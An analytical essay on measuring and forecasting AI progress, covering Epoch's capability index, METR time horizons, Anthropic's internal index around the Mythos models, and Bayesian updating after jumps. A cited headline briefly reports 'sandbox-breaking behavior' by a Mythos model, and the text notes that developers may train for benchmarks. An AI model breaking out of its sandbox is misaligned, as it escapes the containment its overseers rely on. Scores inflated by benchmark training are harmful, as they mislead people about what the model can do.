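A faster rise in ECI scores means faster progress only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI intends it to, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. Degrees of temperature are equal steps, so a rise of two degrees is twice as much warming as a rise of one. Lewis argues that a steady rise in an AI score, by contrast, could reflect a slow, fast or uneven rise in the underlying ability.

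This objection is a serious challenge to the measured speed-up because the records set with and without reasoning hardly overlap on the ECI. The ten records set by models without reasoning lie between 126 and 138, and the thirteen set by reasoning models lie between 137 and 162. If a point above 138 represented only half as much improvement as a point below it, the models could have improved at nearly the same pace throughout, and most of the speed-up would come from the scale.

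The objection is much weaker against the jump, because the jump also appears between models released at the same time in a narrow part of the scale. Stretching the scale could change the size of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still score higher.

The WeirdML index is partial evidence that the statistical method didn't create the speed-up. Epoch AI built it with the same kind of logistic curve and found no acceleration, so the method doesn't automatically make recent progress look faster. METR's time horizon provides another check because it is based on how long tasks take people. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, 14.2 points a year is a doubling every 129 days. This matches METR's latest figure for the period since 2023, although METR found faster doubling from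 2024 onwards.

Working time has a similar problem. A model that can work coherently on a program for four hours may need only a little more skill to do so for eight, because it can already plan and correct its mistakes. Going from four seconds to eight might have taken a larger gain in skill. The horizon would then double faster and faster even if the underlying skills improved at a steady pace. Agreement between the two scales makes errors specific to one of them less likely, but both could overstate gains in skill at the high end.

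The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI notes. A computer can check the answers in these fields, which makes the tasks easy to use in benchmarks and in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overstate some models' capabilities. To reduce the related problem of selective reporting, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

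#### Results from ordinary work

Data from inside AI companies are less tidy but closer to what forecasters care about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results depended greatly on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

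We can estimate a rough time horizon by drawing a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month. The curve crosses 50 percent at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. That pace is slightly slower than METR's, but the time horizons are much shorter, since METR had estimated about twelve hours for a model released in February. With only two points for each curve, the calculation can't support much more than that comparison.

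Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the companies' data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations from METR's trend and the ECI greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research. He finds that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

Both results can be true. OpenAI's agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattens the curve. A flatter curve moves the 50 percent point much further than the 80 percent point, so the agents can attempt much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised will care more about the 80 percent figure, and for that use the benchmark trends seem too optimistic.

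Naam's evidence supports the claim that benchmarks overstate the level and recent growth of AI's practical abilities more strongly than the claim that nothing changed in 2024. The companies' figures begin in 2026, so they include no earlier rate to compare against. Even if AI has improved slowly at ordinary work throughout, it may have improved somewhat faster since 2024, and the slope ratio could be close to the one on the ECI.

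## Claude Mythos Preview and the models released after it

Claude Mythos Preview is a second test of whether a jump in AI brings faster progress, this time within a single company. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to partners that maintain important software, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model's scores were well above the company's earlier trend, and Anthropic has since published comparable scores for five later models.

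### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model, introduces the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as the public index, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few models and benchmarks link the internal and public results, so a score of 160 on one index doesn't mean the same as 160 on the other.

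Anthropic measures a change of pace using only those of its models that beat all its earlier ones. It chooses one of them as the break point, fits a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. With each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the break point, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The rate before the break is almost the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rate after it, which is based on very little data. Only Mythos Preview comes after Opus 4.6, and the two models came out 61 days apart.

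The method also turns any jump into a steeper slope. Suppose a trend rises by b points a year, jumps once by J points and then keeps its old rate. If the first model after the jump comes t years after the last one before it, then:

slope ratio = 1 + J ÷ (b·t)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. With a gap of 61 days, a jump of that size with no change in the underlying rate of progress would give a ratio of about 3.6, or about 2.1 if the later line starts at Opus 4.5. The ratios Anthropic reported are close to these, so a jump alone could roughly account for them.

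Anthropic warned that the error bars were large and that it didn't know whether the new slope would continue. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score. The company also recalculated the index as of each earlier release, to check whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend at the time. That comparison would be useful, but the system card doesn't include the results.

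### Whether AI had caused the rise

The cause mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI research, and most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 is above 2. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its rate of progress.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviewing the people behind the advances, who had made them without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier, weaker models. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also depends on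 computing power. Anthropic also followed up early reports of major research contributions by the model and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different.

If human research caused the jump, as Anthropic says, the old rate should return unless researchers keep making advances of that size. But the jump could still speed up progress by giving those researchers a better tool. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so any speedup should appear in the models that followed.

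### The eight-months-in-two analysis

The essay that found more than eight months of progress in two multiplied the two-month gap by 4.28, Anthropic's highest ratio, to get 8.6 months. Its author also read the scores off Anthropic's graph, at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That 8-point gain would have taken about six months at the old rate. The author noticed the discrepancy and suggested that the graph reading might be off.

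The lower figure is probably closer. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, which had risen 2.3 points in 61 days, so the total gain was about 8 points. At the trend's rate of 13.6 points a year, that gain would have taken seven months instead of two, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. Like the jump from reasoning models, this one is far too small to count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' survey.

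The essay then converted the jump into METR's time horizon. At one doubling every three months, 8.6 months of progress would have raised the horizon from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours. The author took a roughly threefold speed-up as the middle of Anthropic's range, which would mean a doubling every month. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person about five working years by the end of 2026, and tasks that take 300 years by the middle of 2027. The author didn't consider this likely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

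### The models that followed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the first new evidence, nine days after the announcement. Its score was about 1 point above the old trend line, within the usual error. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't raise Anthropic's record or change the slope ratios. It also came out too soon to have gained much from Mythos Preview's help.

Anthropic recalculates the index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, so a model's score varies slightly between system cards. Anthropic published the May scores below with Opus 4.8. The June scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the July scores from the one for Opus 5, and the September scores from the one for Mythos 5.1.

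| System card | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 | | | |
| 9 June | | | 158.9 | 161.3 | | |
| 24 July | | | | 161.3 | 162.1 | |
| 1 September | | | | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |

In the September calculation, which scores Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 together, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points higher. Subtracting the June score for Mythos 5 from the September score for Mythos 5.1 gives a gain of only 0.7 points in twelve weeks, which could suggest that progress had nearly stopped. Taking each difference from a single system card and adding the differences up is therefore safer. The next table does this, starting from Mythos Preview, and compares the results with the old rate of 13.6 points a year, twice that rate and three times that rate.

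| Model | Days after Mythos Preview | Actual gain | Gain at the old rate | At twice the old rate | At three times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 63 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Opus 5 | 108 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 147 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 16.4 |

The scores very closely fit a jump followed by a return to the old rate. In the nearly five months after the jump, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year, or 0.9 times the earlier rate. The slope ratio, measured from Opus 4.6 to the newest model, also fell from about 3.6 in April to about 1.7 in September, as the formula predicts for a jump with no change in rate. If the rate had doubled, the ratio would still have been about 2.5 in September.

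Anthropic reached the same conclusion in stages. In June, it argued that if Mythos Preview had started a cycle of compounding gains, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend line, but the two models were about equally far above it. In July, the company still called the picture "not conclusive". By September, it described the jump as a one-time event that had raised the whole trend line.

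The evidence is strong against the essay's tripled rate but weaker against a doubling. Mythos 5.1's score has a 95 percent interval from 158.2 to 169.0, which extends 7 points above the estimate. A doubled rate would have put the model 6 points higher, which is still within that interval. Part of the error in the index affects neighbouring models in the same way, so the differences between them may be more reliable than the individual scores, but Anthropic doesn't publish intervals for the differences. A rate 30 percent above the old one would have added 1.6 points by September, far too little to detect.

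A return to the old rate doesn't prove that the jump had no effect on later progress. In September, Anthropic wrote that its staff's use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate. Mythos Preview and its successors could therefore have kept progress from slowing, even though the measured trend stayed straight. Even so, the old rate would have given the best forecast of the trend.

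### Model size and the Opus line

Mythos Preview may have been above the trend simply because it was bigger. According to leaked information, it belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz saw support for this explanation in the fact that Opus 4.7, a model from the existing tier, stayed on the old trend. A new size tier would bring a one-off gain, and progress would then continue at the old rate until the company introduced another tier.

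Opus 5 complicates this explanation. It scores an estimated 6 to 6.5 points above Opus 4.8, which came out eight weeks earlier, based on adding up the differences between the system cards. At the old rate, the gain would have been about 2 points. The Opus line therefore seems to have made a similar jump three and a half months after Mythos Preview. The estimate of the gain is rough because Opus 4.8's score came from only 11 evaluations.

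If Opus 5 is about the same size as earlier Opus models, size can't be the whole reason for the jump. Anthropic may have applied the same research advances to the smaller models, or trained them on output from the larger ones. Either would explain why Opus 5 caught up with the company's best models without moving far beyond them. Someone who followed only the Opus line would have seen no jump in April and a large one in July, and might have mistaken the spread of an earlier advance for a new speed-up.

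### What outsiders could check

Almost all of this evidence comes from one company's index, which outsiders can't recalculate without the internal benchmarks. The company also has an interest in the result, because a doubling caused by AI would cross the threshold in its safety policy.

METR's tests before each release provide some outside support. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and, in a finding quoted by Anthropic, called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. METR also said the tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it relied partly on information from Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 then did much better than earlier models in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR saw this as consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills useful for AI research, although it thought Anthropic might have trained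 the model on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on more open-ended research.

METR considered both models unlikely to automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably. Under the essay's fastest projection, the 50 percent time horizon would have exceeded one working year by September. METR's judgement makes that projection look much too high, although it isn't a direct test, since a model can succeed half the time at long software tasks and still be unreliable at research.

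Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has the same underlying model with more safeguards. Independent scores for it are consistent with a return to the old pace. Its record score on Epoch AI's public index in June was almost exactly in line with the industry's pace since late 2024. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked it first on its Intelligence Index, but a ranking doesn't show how fast scores are rising.

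The public index, however, follows the best model from any company. Anthropic could jump above its own trend by catching up with a rival, and the industry's record would hardly change. Ramez Naam tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and found a less impressive jump, but at least one other score in his conversion, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the public figure.

### Release dates and unreleased models

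Anthropic decides when to announce a model, and that date affects both the jump and the later rate. If it had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the slope ratio from Opus 4.6 would have been 1.8 instead of 3.6. If we instead date the model to 24 February, when staff began using an early version, it was more than 7 points above the old line, and progress from then until Mythos 5.1 was only about 9.5 points a year, which looks like a slowdown. Staff presumably used the later models before release too, so this comparison probably understates the later rate, but it shows how much a few weeks can change the result when there are so few models.

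Some models never appear in the public record. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for its own work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI but improved much more on a test of Anthropic's own research problems. He suspects that the index understates the model's abilities because Anthropic didn't train it for a wide range of general skills.

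Even the released models rank differently on that research test, called CoBench. A model receives Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from some past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, and that Mythos 5 had done somewhat worse than Mythos Preview in an earlier version of the test. A company could therefore get faster at AI research while its general index kept rising at the old rate, or its index could start rising faster without its research speeding up.

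If the delay between internal use and release grows, the measured rate of progress will be lower than the true rate. For example, if the delay grew by one month over a five-month period, the released models would cover only four months of internal progress, and the true rate would be 25 percent higher than the measured one. A constant delay doesn't affect the measured rate, because it moves every point by the same amount.

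#### The November models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, compared with 56.3 percent for Fable 5.1. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Mozilla engineer says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for security flaws in Firefox.

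Gains on single benchmarks like these can't show whether the pace changed. On the index's S-shaped curve, the rise from 56.3 to 69.9 percent equals about 3 points if the benchmark has a steepness of 0.2, and about 6 points if the steepness is 0.1. At the old rate, the index would have risen 2.6 points in the ten weeks between the two models, so the same result could be ordinary progress or another jump.

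By then Anthropic was already using a newer model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of an internal Model 3, and that METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times refers to Model 4. He therefore rejects Anthropic's judgement that it is still below its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The scores up to September don't settle this disagreement, because a speed-up that began with Model 3 or Model 4 would be too recent to appear in them.

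## What a jump should do to a forecast of AI capabilities

In November 2026, it was still unclear from Anthropic's scores whether the company's progress had returned to its old rate or moved to a faster one. Forecasters who must make predictions before such questions are answered can give each possibility a probability and revise the probabilities as new scores arrive.

### From a raised chance to a probability

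Suppose a trend has just jumped. Either the old rate will resume or a faster rate will last. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the odds of the faster rate:

odds after the jump = odds before the jump × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of such a jump if a faster rate was beginning, divided by its chance if the old rate was continuing. Suppose that before the jump, the chance that a faster rate was beginning was 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the likelihood ratio is 3, the jump raises the odds to 3 to 4, which is a chance of 43 percent.

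| Chance of a faster rate before the jump | After the jump, likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

The starting probability matters as much as the jump. Someone who starts with a 5 percent probability of faster progress and triples the odds ends up at 14 percent. That person could fully accept Grace's "much heightened chance" and still expect the old rate to continue. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for technological jumps, because that also requires knowing how often progress speeds up after ordinary points. Until then, a forecaster should try several values for the ratio and see whether the decision depends on them.

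### Two rates give two dates

Now suppose that the best AI model has just jumped on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that some milestone lies 20 points above its new level. That is the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Epoch AI's fitted lines give an old rate of 6.4 points a year and a faster rate of 14.2, so:

time at the old rate = 20 ÷ 6.4 = 3.1 years

time at the faster rate = 20 ÷ 14.2 = 1.4 years

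Scores typically fall about 2 points above or below the line. That moves the later date by about four months and the earlier one by less than two months. If the forecaster thinks both rates equally likely, the forecast has one peak about 17 months away, another about 37 months away, and very little probability in between.

Averaging the two rates gives 10.3 points a year, which puts the milestone 23 months away. By then the faster trend would be almost 8 points past the milestone and the old trend almost 8 points short of it, so this is one of the least likely dates. Averaging the two times instead gives 27 months, which is hardly better.

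A small piece of evidence can move the median date by more than a year, because the median shifts from the late peak to the early one when the probability of the faster rate rises past one half. The chance of reaching the milestone by a certain date is more informative. In this example, the chance of reaching it within two years is almost exactly the probability of the faster rate.

The average of the two rates does less harm in a forecast of the score on a fixed date. After one year, the two rates give gains of 6.4 and 14.2 points, so a forecast of 10.3 will be about 4 points off whichever rate is right. That error is tolerable if the forecaster also gives a range that includes both gains.

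### How soon the scores tell the rates apart

After six months the two forecasts differ by 3.9 points, about twice the usual scatter. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a score exactly on the faster line favours the faster rate by:

likelihood ratio = e^(D² ÷ 2s²)

Here D is the difference between the two forecasts, and s is the typical error in the measured gain. If the forecaster knows the level after the jump exactly, s is 2 points. But soon after a jump there is only one score at the new level, and that score has its own error of about 2 points, so s² is 8 instead of 4. The last three columns of the table use this larger error.

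| Months after the jump | Difference in points | Ratio if the new level is known | Ratio with one score at the new level | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 6% | 24% | 56% |
| 6 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 12% | 39% | 72% |
| 9 | 5.9 | 72 | 8.5 | 31% | 68% | 89% |
| 12 | 7.8 | 2,000 | 45 | 70% | 92% | 98% |

Six months is enough for a forecaster who knows the new level well, but most would need nine months to a year. Scores in between help somewhat, mainly by establishing the starting level.

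The first reasoning models provide a real case. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 eleven months later. Scores would have risen from 136.6 to 142.4 in that time at the old rate, and to 149.4 at the faster rate of 14.2 points a year, so GPT-5's score favoured the faster rate by about 37 to 1. Nobody in 2024 knew to test a rate of 14.2, but comparing the old rate with double that rate would have given about 30 to 1.

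Both figures assume that the old rate was 6.4 points a year. Leaving out GPT-4 raises that estimate to 10.8, and GPT-5's score then favours the faster rate by only about 2 to 1. A forecaster unsure of the old rate would have gained more from studying the years before the jump than from waiting a few extra months after it.

### Which past to extrapolate

A forecaster who fits a line to all past data assumes that the rate has never changed. If it has, the forecast's error will grow every year. A forecaster who uses only the data since the break avoids that error but has few scores to fit. With five scores over six months and a scatter of 2 points, the fitted rate has a standard error of about 5 points a year, so a true rate of 14.2 could easily be estimated as 9 or 19. With eight scores over a year, the standard error falls to about 2.

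The worst choice is a window that starts just before the jump, a mistake that inflated the early slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview. If scores jumped 4.7 points and then rose at the old rate of 6.4 points a year, this window would give a rate of 15.8 points a year over the first six months. The window should start with the first score after the jump, or the fitted equation should include a separate term for the jump.

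Forecasters can also use past data to choose the window, by comparing how well windows of different lengths predict scores they weren't fitted to. Epoch AI judges its candidate curves this way. In Farmer and Lafond's cost data, longer windows did better. But AI has only a few years of comparable scores and perhaps two changes of pace, so this test is little help in choosing a window to use after the next jump.

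Some trends speed up only because their parts grow at different rates. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026, according to Todd. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share grew. If each company kept its own rate, the total could never grow faster than ten times a year. Forecasting the companies separately would respect that limit, which a forecast that extended the total's acceleration would eventually exceed.

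### When the faster rate is a burst

A third possibility is that progress stays fast for a while and then slows. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* contrasts METR's old estimate, that time horizons double every seven months (about 3.3 times a year), with recent growth of ten times a year. Its author expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Popst's argument about methods that grow quickly from a small base follows the same reasoning.

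The table shows how long it would take to gain 20 or 40 points.

| Course of progress after the jump | Years to gain 20 points | Years to gain 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate throughout | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Faster for six months, then the old rate | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Faster for one year, then the old rate | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Faster for two years, then the old rate | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Faster throughout | 1.4 | 2.8 |
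| Faster for one year, then no progress | never | never |

If a burst lasts one year, progress reaches 20 points after 1.9 years, the same date that averaging the rates gave. So a forecaster who thinks bursts are plausible should put some probability on dates between the two peaks. The length of the burst hardly matters for a milestone that would be reached before the burst ends, but it matters a lot for one twice as far away.

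Until a burst ends, its scores look exactly like those of a lasting acceleration. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 percent probability that the old rate continues, 30 percent on a one-year burst and 20 percent on a lasting acceleration. After nine months of scores that match the faster rate, the probabilities are 11, 54 and 36 percent. The old rate is now much less likely, but the burst is still one and a half times as likely as the lasting acceleration, as it was at the start.

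That split has to come from other evidence. Of the seven historical jumps with usable figures, four were followed by faster progress in the first ten years, and then by slower progress than before the jump. Those technologies are a selected group, and it isn't obvious what period in AI would correspond to ten years. Even so, a forecaster who puts the probability of a burst at only a few percent needs a reason to expect AI to differ from superconductors and jet cars.

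### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published several revisions of its forecasts, some to earlier dates and some to later ones. It forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also be as good as the best human researchers at judging which experiments to run. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

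| Published | Milestone | Earlier date | New date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 2027 to 2028 | 2032 | New model of how AI speeds up research |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder, Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder, Eli Lifland's median | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
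| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland's median | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The dates in the first row come from the group's models, and the others are personal forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes most of the December delay to better modelling and less to new data. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less than the earlier model had assumed, until AI could do all the coding. Kokotajlo, the group's director, wrote that the result clashed with his intuition that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model.

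Three months later the forecasts moved earlier by a year or more. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's new set of tasks and the results of three new models, which continued the fast growth seen since 2024. If ten more doublings were needed, Kokotajlo's change would bring the date forward by 15 months. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by another six months.

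The group's forecasts moved furthest towards earlier dates after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the group's forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They named METR's report as their biggest source of evidence. Kokotajlo had previously given progress like this only about a 4 percent chance.

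Bayes' rule shows why a surprise of that size can justify a large revision. If the observed speed-up had a 30 percent chance under a hypothesis and a 4 percent chance overall, the hypothesis becomes 30 ÷ 4, or 7.5, times as probable once the speed-up happens. A hypothesis that started at 10 percent would end at 75 percent. This calculation assumes that the speed-up was measured correctly, so the revision should be smaller if the measurement could easily be wrong.

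When a forecast has an early and a late peak, a small shift in probability between them can move the median from one to the other, so Lifland's move of about three years doesn't imply an equally large change in his view of the world. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also argued that forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, based on evidence that was already public.

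Assumptions about how much AI helps with research played a large part in both the longest delay and the sharpest advance. In December the group lowered its estimate of that help, and eleven months later it raised the estimate because of METR's measurement. The quality of that measurement therefore matters a lot.

### How far AI has sped up research

METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period began in March 2024, so it already included most of the faster progress that came with reasoning models. If METR is right, this is a further acceleration.

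The figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If the industry improved at 1.4 times Epoch AI's rate of 14.2 points a year, it would gain about 20 points a year and reach the milestone in the earlier example in one year.

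The period since October 2025 also includes Mythos Preview's jump. Growth at 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year is about 26 points a year, and the jump accounts for 5.8 of them. Without it, the ratio would be roughly 1.5. This is only a rough check, because METR fitted its own trend to more models, but it suggests a forecaster shouldn't assume the full 1.9 will continue. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models, so it also depends heavily on a few models that outsiders have never used.

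METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. METR was very unsure of this share and thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model sped up their work by up to 12 times, according to Infobae. METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

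Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on people's impressions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output can't have grown eightfold, but Kwa concluded from several economic models that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the gain is smaller. Others at METR disagreed with his modelling and his conclusion.

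Researchers also disagree about what else could explain the speed-up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments, so both findings can be true. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself also cautions that the speed-up may apply only to clearly specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

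Outsiders can't resolve these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was missing too much, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who called for far more and better evidence. METR had the same access when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the July models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

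METR's result is good evidence that AI gives research at least some help, but weaker evidence for any particular rate. A reasonable forecaster could use a rate anywhere from about 1.3 to 2 for the coming year, and would have trouble defending a single number.

### Forecasts from recent and long trends

Most people who forecast AI progress in 2025 underestimated it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

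| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

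Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, and many others missed the benchmark scores by even more. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment.

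One reason Todd gives for his errors is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or fade, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends. That midpoint was less likely than either trend. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and his forecasts came out too low.

He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent. With a steepness of 0.2, each takes about 4 index points, while going from 10 to 12 percent takes only 1. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent, a forecast of another 2 percentage points next time will be far too low, even if the pace never changes. Some forecasters who seem to have missed the acceleration may therefore have misread the scale.

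METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison of recent and long-run trends. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run, and noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. On METR's later set of tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The long-run trend would have predicted about 6.5 hours and a four-month doubling time about 10 hours, so both were too low, but the recent trend was closer.

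Anthropic's released models showed the opposite in 2026. After Mythos Preview, the company's earlier rate of progress predicted the next five months much better than the steeper rates from its latest few models. So recent data predicted better when they covered more than a year of fast progress, but worse when they covered little more than the jump.

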